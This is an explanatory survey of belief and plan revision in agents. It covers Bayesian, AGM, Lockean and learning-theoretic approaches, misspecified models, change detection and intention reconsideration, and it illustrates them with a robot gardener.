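Critics call an auxiliary *ad hoc* when someone introduces it only to save a theory. Gershman treats such an auxiliary as simply a hypothesis that had a low prior but makes the awkward data very probable, and he judges it by those two probabilities. But they can't fully explain why some auxiliaries are better than others. Vulcan explained Mercury's orbit much as Neptune had explained that of Uranus, and after Neptune another unseen planet was hardly far-fetched. Astronomers could distinguish the two hypotheses by looking for the planets, and they found only Neptune. When an experiment by Michelson and Morley failed to find the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide it. Karl Popper objected that this merely restored agreement with the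 experiment.

Independent tests also settle disputes over instruments. In the 1920s, Rutherford and Pettersson ran similar experiments on radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could reach it. They reported just as many flashes, which showed that the fault was in the observers, regardless of what anyone believed about the physics.

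Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that scientists often solve Duhem's problem by testing auxiliaries separately, and that the Bayesian formula does not solve it. The formula depends heavily on the agent's prior beliefs, so two agents with the same evidence can blame different things. But a Bayesian can make full use of separate tests. The robot that gave its sensor only a 50% chance of working had a credence of 0.82 in the valve after the dry reading. It can now test the sensor in a glass of water. Its credence in the valve drops to zero if the sensor works and returns to 0.9 if the sensor fails, however much it trusted the sensor beforehand.

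*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's approach on similar grounds, arguing that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary has stood up to tests and that this handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian account does. Duhem's point still applies to a separate test, because that test relies on auxiliaries of its own, such as the assumption that the glass contains water. But the robot can usually find a test whose auxiliaries are much safer than the one it is testing.

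### Revising a causal model in layers

So far the agent has had two assumptions to choose between. A realistic model has many, and some are more basic than others. A *causal model*, for example, has two layers. Its *graph* has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second, and its *equations* give the size and form of each effect. When a prediction fails, the agent can often fix the model by changing an equation without changing the graph.

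*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) develops a theory of such repairs. Its agent assigns probabilities to causal models, acts by setting some variables, and observes others. The agent updates its probabilities by conditioning on each observation. If nothing it considered possible could have produced an observation, it switches to fallback beliefs given by a conditional probability system.

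In one special case of the theory, each set of credences covers every possible set of equations on a single graph. The agent adjusts its equations by Bayes' rule and changes the graph only when no equations on it could explain the data. Suppose the robot controls a valve and a lamp, and its graph has an arrow from the valve to soil moisture but none from the lamp. If watering raises the reading by five points instead of ten, the robot only needs a new equation. If watering raises the reading with the lamp off but not with it on, and nothing is random, no equation on this graph can explain the readings, so the robot needs a graph with an arrow from the lamp. If there are random influences, the robot may never abandon a poor graph, just as a hundred dry readings never made it switch to a fallback.

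In the paper's examples, agents act on wrong models. A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the snakes to disappear. His model doesn't include people breeding cobras for the money. When the cobra population doubles, which his model cannot explain, he adopts a better model and cancels the bounty. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees a reason to change its belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only observations that leave those beliefs unchanged.

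They prove that if nothing is random, an agent whose fallbacks include the true model always reaches a steady state, though it may be wrong there, as the tribe is. With randomness, it may never settle. Suppose one model implies that watering works 75 percent of the time in the morning and 50 percent in the evening, and a second model implies the reverse. In fact it works half the time at either hour. A robot that considers only these two models and waters in the morning will gradually come to favor the second and switch to evenings. The evening results will then fit the first model better, so the robot will switch back, and it will keep switching forever. A model check on its whole record would show that both models are wrong.

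The governor recovers only because his fallback happens to be the true model. The paper also describes an agent that suspects its models are incomplete and values discovering something it cannot foresee. Such an agent might skip the ritual out of curiosity, but only if it valued the possible discovery more than the sunrise it expected to lose.

### Letting rival models choose the next experiment

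Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, built a working system that revises causal models in layers. It uses large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to run simulated scientific experiments. It keeps several rival causal models and repeats four steps:

1. Choose the experiment on which the rivals' predictions differ most, and record each prediction in advance.
2. Run the experiment and describe in words the pattern that each model missed. This description is a *correction rule*.
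3. Make the smallest set of edits that would satisfy the rule. Change numbers and the form of equations if that is enough, and add or remove arrows or hidden variables only if it is not.
4. Test the edited model against all earlier results, and discard it if it contradicts them.

In one run, the system had to work out how three genes affect one another. After four observations, it favored a model in which gene B activates gene C over a rival in which B suppresses C. It then chose experiments for which the two models made different predictions. In one region with little B, the first model predicted an output of about 25 and the second about 78, and the observed value was 115. After 16 observations, the system changed B's effect on C from activation to suppression and kept the other links. Both models were among the system's initial candidates, so it did not have to invent a new explanation.

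On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, the system, using GPT-5.5, got the law right on the first attempt 56 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.5 without the system and 11 percent for the best competing method. It also needed fewer experiments. On 45 gene networks, using GPT-5.6-Luna, it recovered the whole network 77 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the model without the system. It had the highest success rate on all 14 materials design tasks.

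Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how well it explained the physical laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system, with six rival models | 75% |
| Free rewriting instead of targeted edits | 71% |
| No correction rules | 66% |
| Only one model | 63% |
| No predictions recorded in advance | 63% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |

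Targeted edits made a fairly small difference, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of trying shallow changes before deep ones. Choosing experiments that separated the rivals made a much larger difference. Like Chadwick's test and the glass of water, this suggests that an agent may gain more from finding an observation that would distinguish the possible faults than from working out which assumption is most likely to be at fault. Such observations are easy to get in a simulation. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried the system on real experiments, where data are noisy, each intervention costs money, and nobody has the true model to compare the answer with.

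## Whether the rules agree and whether they lead to the truth

When nobody can check an agent's conclusions directly, general results about its revision rule can still help people judge how far to trust those conclusions. Theorists study whether two rules would ever give different answers, and whether an agent following a given rule would reach the truth if it kept observing for long enough.

### Turning credences into beliefs

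AGM deals with beliefs and Bayes' rule with credences, so comparing them requires a rule that connects beliefs to credences. The simplest is the *Lockean thesis*, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. It says that an agent believes a sentence if and only if its credence in that sentence is at least t, a threshold above one half. A Lockean agent revises its beliefs by conditionalizing and then checking which sentences reach the threshold.

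Suppose the plant robot has a slow sensor, so a reading may stay dry even when the valve works. Its threshold is 0.8.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a dry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Valve works, reading stays dry | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Valve works, reading rises | 0.55 | 0 |
| Valve has failed, reading stays dry | 0.15 | 0.33 |

At first the robot believes that the valve works, because its credence is 0.85. It has no belief about the reading. A dry reading therefore contradicts nothing it believes, and by the AGM postulate of Vacuity it should keep all its old beliefs. But the reading lowers its credence that the valve works to 0.67, so a Lockean robot stops believing it. The Lockean answer seems better here, because a dry reading is evidence that the valve doesn't work, and AGM has no way to register evidence that weakens a belief without contradicting it.

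In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) find that a Lockean agent always satisfies three of the AGM postulates, Success, Inclusion and Extensionality. Inclusion holds because the probability of "if E, then X", read as "not E, or X", is never less than P(X | E). So if X reaches the threshold for belief after the agent learns E, "if E, then X" had already reached it. An AGM agent with the same initial beliefs could have deduced X from that conditional and E.

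Closure and Consistency can fail. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. Setting the threshold at 1 removes every conflict with AGM, but the agent then believes only what it is certain of, and it cannot use conditionalization to revise when one of those beliefs turns out to be false.

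### The golden threshold

A Lockean agent with a low threshold can behave very oddly. It may believe both E and X, learn that E is indeed true, and conclude that X is false. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, identify the thresholds at which this can happen. The argument is short:

1. The agent believed E, so P(E) ≥ t.
2. After learning E it believes "not X", so P(not X | E) ≥ t. Multiplying the two gives P(E and not X) ≥ t².
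3. The agent believed X, so P(not X) ≤ 1 − t. "E and not X" cannot be more probable than "not X", so t² ≤ 1 − t.

The last inequality holds only if t is at most the inverse of the golden ratio, (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the agent assigns credence 0.40 to "E and not X", 0.22 to "E and X" and 0.38 to "X and not E". It believes E (0.62) and X (0.60). When it learns E, its credence in "not X" rises to 0.65, so it switches from believing X to believing "not X".

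With a higher threshold, the agent can still lose a belief in this way but cannot reverse one. If the threshold is 0.8 and the agent's credences are 0.8 in E, 0.8 in X and 0.6 in both together, learning E lowers its credence in X to 0.75, which is below the threshold.

The same number marks the limit of guaranteed agreement with AGM. Suppose the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, it believes X, and E is compatible with everything it believes. It cannot believe that E and X are not both true, because "not E" would follow. So P(E and X) is greater than 1 − t. If the agent already believes E, it also believes "E and X", and X stays above the threshold when it learns E. If it does not believe E, then P(E) is less than t, which gives

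P(X | E) > (1 − t) / t

The right-hand side is at least t whenever t² ≤ 1 − t, which holds for thresholds up to about 0.618. An agent with such a threshold and consistent, closed beliefs therefore never drops a belief when it learns something compatible with what it believes. Eva and colleagues prove that such an agent also satisfies AGM's supplementary postulates.

This agreement is hard to get in practice. If the robot in the table lowered its threshold to 0.6, it would still believe that the valve works after a dry reading. But before the reading, it would believe that the valve works (0.85) and that either the valve has failed or the reading will rise (0.70), but not that the reading will rise (0.55), which follows from the other two. Its beliefs would not be closed under logical consequence, so the guarantee would not apply.

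Hannes Leitgeb reconciles the two approaches differently. He requires a belief to be stable, meaning that its probability stays above one half whatever the agent learns that is compatible with it. "The valve works" passes this test because even the worst such evidence, a dry reading, leaves its probability at 0.67. But to keep believing it after that reading, the robot would have to lower its threshold for belief from 0.8 to 0.67 or less. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that it is unclear why lowering the threshold would be rational, unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

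### Revising beliefs without looking at the numbers

In 2012 Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly asked whether an agent could revise its beliefs without consulting its credences and still reach the beliefs that conditionalization would have given it. They call this *tracking* conditionalization. They proved that AGM revision cannot track conditionalization under any sensible rule for turning credences into beliefs, and proposed a method that can.

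Their agent divides the possibilities into answers to a question. It rejects an answer if some rival is more probable by more than a fixed factor, and believes that the truth is among the rest. Suppose the factor is 3 and the answers are the three rows of the table. "Valve works, reading rises" is 3.7 times as probable as "valve has failed", so the robot rejects the failure and believes that the valve works. A dry reading rules out "valve works, reading rises". The only remaining rival is just twice as probable as "valve has failed", so the robot no longer rejects the failure and stops believing that the valve works.

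The robot didn't need its credences for that last step. Conditionalization preserves the ratios between the surviving answers' credences, so the robot could have listed in advance which answers beat which. A plausibility ordering cannot represent this list. "Valve works, reading stays dry" neither beats nor loses to either of the other two answers, so an ordering would have to rank it equal to both. That would make the other two equal to each other, but one of them beats the other.

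Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object that Lin and Kelly's agent can believe things that are very improbable. Suppose someone holds a deck of cards that is 90 percent likely to be ordinary and 10 percent likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. If the question is which deck it is and which card she will draw, each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, so the trick deck is nearly six times as probable as any of them. With a factor of 5, she believes that she holds the trick deck, although this is only 10 percent likely.

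In another of their cases, the deck is ordinary with probability 1/5, and the remaining 4/5 is spread evenly over 52 trick decks, each made of copies of a different card. If the question is which deck she holds, Lin and Kelly's agent initially believes it is the ordinary one. But whatever card she draws, the matching trick deck becomes four times as probable as the ordinary deck. With a factor of 3, she will then believe she holds a trick deck, which she could have foreseen before drawing.

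Goodman and Salow's theory lies between AGM and the Lockean view. The agent ranks the answers by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches the threshold, and rejects the rest. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold is 0.99. The agent believes that heads will come within seven flips, which has a probability of 0.992. After a tail, it believes that heads will come within the *next* seven, so it no longer believes that seven flips in all will be enough. AGM does not allow this change, because a tail was compatible with what the agent believed. An AGM agent with the same initial belief would have to be sure, after six tails in a row, that the seventh flip would be heads.

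| What can happen | AGM | Lockean, t above 0.618 | Lin and Kelly | Goodman and Salow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has inconsistent beliefs | No | Yes | No | No |
| It drops a belief on learning something compatible with its beliefs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It drops a belief on learning something it already believed | No | Yes | No | No |
| It gains a belief on learning something it already believed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
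| It believes something with a credence below one half | – | No | Yes | No |

In both question-based theories, what the agent believes depends on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to flip a fair coin 100 times. If the question is how many heads there will be, the agent can believe that there will be no more than 90. If the question is which exact sequence will occur, all the answers are equally probable, so the agent can't reject any of them and has no opinion about the number of heads.

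### What counts as finding the truth

An agent could follow any of these theories and still never find out what is wrong with its valve. *Formal learning theory* studies whether a method of forming beliefs eventually reaches the truth. Baltag and colleagues apply it to conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision, the three policies for changing a plausibility ordering.

This set-up has a finite or infinite set of possible worlds and a set of things the agent could observe. The agent receives an endless stream of true observations, which eventually includes every true thing it could observe. The agent *identifies* the actual world if, from some point on, it always believes that it is in exactly that world. It need not know that it has reached that point.

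A set of worlds is *learnable* if some method would identify the actual world, whichever one in the set it is. A revision policy is *universal* if, for every learnable set, it succeeds with at least one initial plausibility ordering. It may fail with other orderings, and there is no limit on how long the agent may take.

The initial ordering matters because some facts can't be observed. The robot can see a slug, but it can't observe that there are no slugs anywhere in the bed. If it starts by believing that there are slugs and there are none, no observation will correct it. It should start by believing that there are none and change its mind when it sees one. Gierasimczuk and Skafte (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, compare this preference for worlds that fit the data tightly to Occam's razor.

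Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning is universal by building a suitable ordering of worlds for any learnable set. Each world in such a set has a *tell-tale*, a finite group of observations that are true in it. If all of these are also true in another world, then some other observation is true in that world but false in the first. Under the ordering, once a world's tell-tale has appeared, the agent has ruled out every world it ranked above that one. The actual world is then at the top and stays there, because no true observation can rule it out. Lexicographic revision is also universal, because with true observations it always leads to the same beliefs as conditioning.

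### How minimal revision gets stuck

Suppose the bed has slugs, mildew or both, and the robot can observe either problem but never its absence. To be able to learn that there are only slugs, the robot must start by ranking "slugs only" above "both", since repeatedly seeing slugs would never rule out "both". Likewise, to be able to learn that there is only mildew, it must start by ranking "mildew only" above "both". Now suppose the bed has both.

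| Observation | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | slugs, mildew, both | slugs, mildew, both | slugs, mildew, both |
| Slugs | slugs, both | slugs, both, mildew | slugs, mildew, both |
| Mildew | both | both, mildew, slugs | mildew, slugs, both |
| Slugs | both | both, slugs, mildew | slugs, mildew, both |

Under minimal revision, the robot changes its mind every time it sees the other problem, and it never considers that it might have both. Each observation promotes only the most plausible world that fits, which is never the world with both problems. The robot's only record of the earlier observation is its ordering, and the next promotion erases that record. No other initial ordering helps, so minimal revision is not universal.

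Minimal revision does succeed under more favorable conditions. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* that it can learn the truth whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are all true together only in that world. The agent can start by ranking all the worlds equally and wait until only one is left at the top. This covers every case with finitely many worlds in which the agent can observe the absence of a thing as well as its presence. A robot able to establish that there was no mildew could therefore use minimal revision safely, as long as it made no mistakes.

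### Orderings with no top

For some learnable sets, even conditioning needs an unusual ordering. Suppose the gardener sends the robot true reports of the form "there are at most k slugs", and will eventually send the tightest one. The robot should always guess the largest number the reports allow. If the first report is "at most 40", the robot guesses 40, and later reports bring the guess down to the true number, say 12.

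If the robot starts with a most plausible number, such as 5, no true report can change its belief, because every true report, such as "at most 20" or "at most 12", would also be true if there were 5 slugs. To avoid this, the robot has to rank 6 above 5, 7 above 6, and so on forever, so that no number is the most plausible. Logicians call such an ordering *non-well-founded*, and the usual versions of AGM exclude it. Baltag and colleagues show that without such orderings, no AGM-like policy is universal.

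The drawback of this ordering is that before the first report, the robot believes that there are more than 10 slugs, more than 1,000, and so on for every number. These beliefs can't all be true together, although each could be true on its own. If the robot can also receive reports of the form "there are more than k slugs", it doesn't need such an ordering, and conditioning and lexicographic revision work with an ordinary list of numbers.

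### Errors and groups

The results so far assume that every observation is true. Baltag and colleagues also consider streams with a finite number of false observations, each of which a later observation corrects. Conditioning fails on these streams because a single false observation can permanently delete the actual world. Lexicographic revision still succeeds as long as the agent can observe the negation of anything it can observe. If the agent revises by p, then by any series of other observations, and then by "not p", it ends with the same ordering as if it had never observed p.

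Minimal revision fails again, even with only four worlds. Suppose the bed has slugs but no mildew, and the robot starts with no opinion. It receives the reports "mildew", "no slugs" and "slugs", followed by "no mildew" over and over. The first two reports are false, and the later ones correct them. Baccini and colleagues use a stream of this form to show that the robot never forms a lasting opinion about slugs. The worlds without mildew were still tied at the bottom of the robot's ranking when the report of slugs arrived, so that report did not separate them.

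The result for lexicographic revision depends on the errors eventually stopping. A sensor that misreads one time in twenty for as long as it runs doesn't meet this condition. Lexicographic revision always trusts the latest reading, so the robot's belief would change with every misreading. The robot would do better with probabilities, which let it weigh the readings against each other.

Gierasimczuk and Skafte extend the framework to groups of agents that start with the same ordering and see different parts of the evidence. If the agents use conditioning, the group can keep only the worlds that none of them has ruled out. It then learns exactly what a single agent with all the evidence could learn.

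Beliefs are harder to combine across a group whose members use lexicographic revision. Suppose three robots start out believing that there are no slugs, and only one of them sees a slug. If the group keeps only the rankings that all three share, it has no opinion about whether there are slugs. If it takes a majority vote, the two robots that saw no slug outvote the one that did. Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose a merge that favors an agent's new ranking when it reverses the one the agent started with. They conjecture that this merge would let such groups learn from true observations, but have not proved it. The merge can go wrong when one robot reports a slug by mistake and another receives the correction, because only the mistaken robot has changed its ranking. Gierasimczuk and Skafte suggest giving priority to agents with later observations, which requires the group to know who observed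 what and when.

### When the truth is among a Bayesian's hypotheses

For a Bayesian agent, the result depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the data. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over every possible observation y. The divergence is zero if Q gives each observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. If the observations are independent, the log odds between two hypotheses after n of them are approximately

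log prior odds of Q₁ against Q₂ + n × [ D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁) ]

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the other term grows with every observation. If Q₁ is true, its divergence is zero, so the odds in its favor grow exponentially against any rival that predicts differently. If an agent gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, its credence in that hypothesis will therefore approach 1. Statisticians call this property *consistency*.

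A Bayesian agent always expects its credence to concentrate near the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) includes a proof that, under the agent's own prior, this will almost certainly happen. But the prior gives no probability to the truth lying outside the hypothesis space, so the agent would be just as confident if its model were wrong.

### When the truth is missing

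Robert Berk's 1966 theorem covers misspecified models, in which every hypothesis diverges from the truth. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it, the agent's credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. This follows from the same formula. The agent's credence in the closest hypothesis can approach 1 even if that hypothesis describes the world poorly.

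Suppose the soil in the robot's bed now repels water, so that 45 percent of readings stay dry even though the valve works. The robot has only two hypotheses. If the valve works, 10 percent of readings should stay dry, and if it sticks, 60 percent should.

| Hypothesis | Predicted share of dry readings | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The valve works | 10% | 0.41 |
| The valve sticks | 60% | 0.05 |

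After 20 readings, nine of them dry, the data favor a sticking valve by about 1,350 to 1. If the robot began with even odds, it is now 99.9 percent sure that the valve sticks. If it began 99 percent sure that the valve worked, it is now 93 percent sure that it sticks. More readings will only make it more certain. But its conclusion is false, and the new valve it would order would make no difference.

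Credence does not always settle on one hypothesis. If the true rate were 50 percent and the robot considered only 25 and 75 percent, both would be equally far from the truth. The log odds would then wander at random, and the robot would keep switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) deals with agents whose actions affect what they observe. The hypothesis closest to the truth then depends on what the agent has been doing, as with the robot that kept switching between morning and evening watering.

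The theorem also needs further conditions when the number of hypotheses is infinite. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to very large models under suitable assumptions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumption about the prior is not enough. The 2014 paper on linear models finds that Bayesian inference can fail even to settle near the best available hypothesis, and proposes a repair.

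A conditioning agent in Baltag and colleagues' framework may discover that its hypothesis space is wrong, because its observations can rule out every world in that space. The robot with two hypotheses about its valve can't discover its error this way, since both hypotheses give every series of readings a positive probability. A model check could reveal the error, but only after many readings. If the valve did stick, the probability of nine or fewer dry readings in 20 would be about 0.13, which is not low enough to cast doubt on the model. The probability of 45 or fewer in 100 would be about 0.002, but by then the robot would have been almost certain of the wrong answer for 80 readings.

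## How readily an agent should reconsider: adaptability against stability

A robot that needs 100 readings to detect that its model is wrong may water its plants badly for most of the summer. If it needed fewer readings, it would notice real changes sooner, but it would also mistake random variation for change more often. Statisticians have worked out how much speed an agent must give up to avoid false alarms.

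### Running averages

The simplest way to track something that may change is a *running average*. Suppose the robot scores each watering 1 if the reading rises and 0 if it stays dry, and wants to estimate its current success rate. After each watering it computes

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest score

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the *learning rate*. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced charts based on this average in 1959 to monitor industrial processes.

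If the success rate suddenly changes, the estimate on average closes a fraction a of the remaining gap at each step, so it lags by about 1/a steps. A larger a shortens the lag, but accidental dry readings then move the estimate further. While nothing changes, the variance V of the estimate settles where V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ². Here σ² is the variance of a single observation, and the observations are independent. Solving for V gives

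V = σ² × a / (2 − a)

The table compares two learning rates for a robot whose true success rate is 0.9 until it falls to 0.5.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | About 10 waterings | About 2 waterings |
| Noise variance, as a share of σ² | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Typical error before the fall | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Average estimate five waterings after the fall | 0.74 | 0.51 |

According to a formula in *EWMACHART Statement*, a page of the manual for SAS statistical software, the slower average is as steady as a plain average of the last 19 observations, and the faster one is only as steady as a plain average of the last three. The lag multiplied by the noise share is 1/(2 − a), which is between a half and one for every learning rate a. The robot therefore has to roughly double the lag to halve the noise.

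### Waiting for evidence of a change

A running average gives every reading the same weight, whether or not anything has changed. The robot could instead keep its old estimate until it has good evidence of a change. The standard method is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The robot keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each observation x it computes

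S_new = max(0, S_old + ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of x if nothing has changed, and p₁(x) is its probability after the change. The robot raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

If the robot is watching for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, each dry reading adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to S, and each rise subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 6.9, five dry readings in a row are always enough for an alarm. S never drops below zero, so a long run of successes can't greatly delay the alarm when the valve later starts to fail. Without that rule, 1,000 waterings with a working valve would bring S to about −370, and the robot would need more than 700 waterings after the fall to get back to zero. Unlike Ortoleva's threshold, which applies to the probability of a single event, this one applies to evidence that builds up over many events.

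Gary Lorden asked in 1971 how fast any such method could be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, he considered all methods whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ, and looked for the one with the smallest worst-case delay. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) specifies that the worst case covers both the time of the change and the observations before it. Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, the least possible delay is about

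ln γ / D(p₁‖p₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why. Each observation after the change adds D to the total on average, and the total has to reach about ln γ. CUSUM comes close to this limit, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method does better on Lorden's criterion.

| Success rate falls from 0.9 to | Divergence | Delay at one false alarm per thousand | Delay at one per million |
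|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 156 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 4 | 8 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay in detecting a change, so when the change is large, an agent can make false alarms very rare with a modest added delay. A small change takes much longer to detect, and no cleverer method will shorten that delay. To detect it sooner, the robot needs better observations, such as readings from a flow meter on the valve.

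CUSUM also requires the robot to specify in advance what change to look for. If it looks for a fall to 0.5 and the rate falls only to 0.8, the CUSUM total still tends to drop after each watering, so any alarm will be due to chance.

### How often does the world change?

A Bayesian agent does not have to fix the new success rate in advance. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, have the agent keep a probability for each possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. When a new observation arrives, the agent takes these steps:

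1. For each run length, compute how probable the observation was, using only data from that run.
2. Multiply this by the old probability of the run length and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a change at each step. The result goes to a run that is one step longer.
3. Do the same with H in place of 1 − H and add up the results. The sum goes to a run length of zero.
4. Scale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

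To predict the next observation, the agent averages the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. This is ordinary conditionalization with a prior that allows for change, so the agent never has to step outside its model. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu developed the same method independently.

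Adams and MacKay tried their method on measurements from a drilled well, where the rock changes abruptly between layers. The probable run length, meaning the time since the last change, dropped to zero at the boundaries. Predictions became less certain just afterward because the method had little data from the new layer. An agent using it therefore learns quickly after a change and slowly during a long stable run, a pattern psychologists have also looked for in people.

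If changes come every λ steps on average and are equally likely at any time, H = 1/λ. *BLAST* (2025) calls this a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about when changes occur. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive. The next table shows how much λ matters, assuming that a long record has fixed the robot's old success rate at 0.9 and that every rate is equally likely after a change. Each entry is the robot's credence that a change has occurred since the dry readings began.

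| Dry readings in a row | λ = 20 | λ = 250 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

After three dry readings, a robot that expects frequent changes is almost sure that something has changed, while one that expects rare changes still thinks it has had bad luck, and both are reasoning correctly from their priors. Adams and MacKay used a λ of 250 for the well and for stock returns, and 1,000 for weekly records of coal mining disasters. Someone has to choose this number or give the agent a prior over it, and a robot new to its garden has little to base it on. The method also assumes that what happened before a change carries no information about what comes after, so a robot whose valve sticks in every frost would have to learn the new success rate from scratch each time.

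### Why plans should be stable

An agent also has to decide when to reconsider its plans, because reconsidering takes time even when the agent can easily tell that something has changed. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance. People cannot think everything through at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Plans help with neither if people keep reconsidering them, so the default should normally be to leave a plan alone.

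An agent has to reconsider a plan when it learns, for example, that it cannot carry the plan out. Bratman is more interested in news that only weakens the case for a plan, as when someone on her way to the theater finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, or hears of a concert she could attend instead. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no reason to act once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this ignores the time and effort that reconsidering takes. The theatergoer has probably fitted other plans around the play, and she would have to rework those too. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that it would have dropped on reflection, if the effort of reconsidering outweighs the benefit of dropping the plan.

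A person can't weigh the effort of reconsidering every time, because weighing it is itself deliberation. People mostly rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges a habit by its expected long-run results. He defends acting on a good habit only when the person does not stop to think, because following it after seeing that it gives the wrong answer would be a kind of rule-worship. He conjectures that designers of artificial planners may not need this limit.

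*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already turned the idea into a design for such planners. A filter that needs little computation discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current plans, unless the option triggers an *override*, in which case the agent deliberates about it fully. The paper calls an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and *bold* when it does not. Its example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display.

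| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it saved |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Keeps to the plan | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
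| A slightly better spare, but comparing would delay important work | Keeps to the plan | Yes |

No override can get all such cases right. If the designers make Rosie less likely to reconsider unnecessarily, Rosie will miss more changes worth making.

### Bold and cautious agents in simulation

Researchers tested these policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe in *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear as it moves. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. The most cautious did so at every clock tick, others after a set number of ticks, and the boldest only after finishing their current plan. Cariani recounts in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*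 (2024) that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world sped up, its advantage grew and then shrank. In a slow world there are few new options to ignore, so ignoring them saves little. In a very fast one, the agent completes so few tasks that missing a good opportunity lowers its score more.

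The studies' results differ for worlds that change very fast, where caution won in one study and never won clearly in the other. The time planning takes may be part of the reason. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), varied this from zero to four time steps per plan. When planning took no time, the bold agent won until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and the cautious agent won after that. When a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it made a new plan after every move.

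Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that chose for itself when to reconsider. It kept heading for its current hole as long as

distance to that hole < average distance to a square / number of new holes expected since it last deliberated

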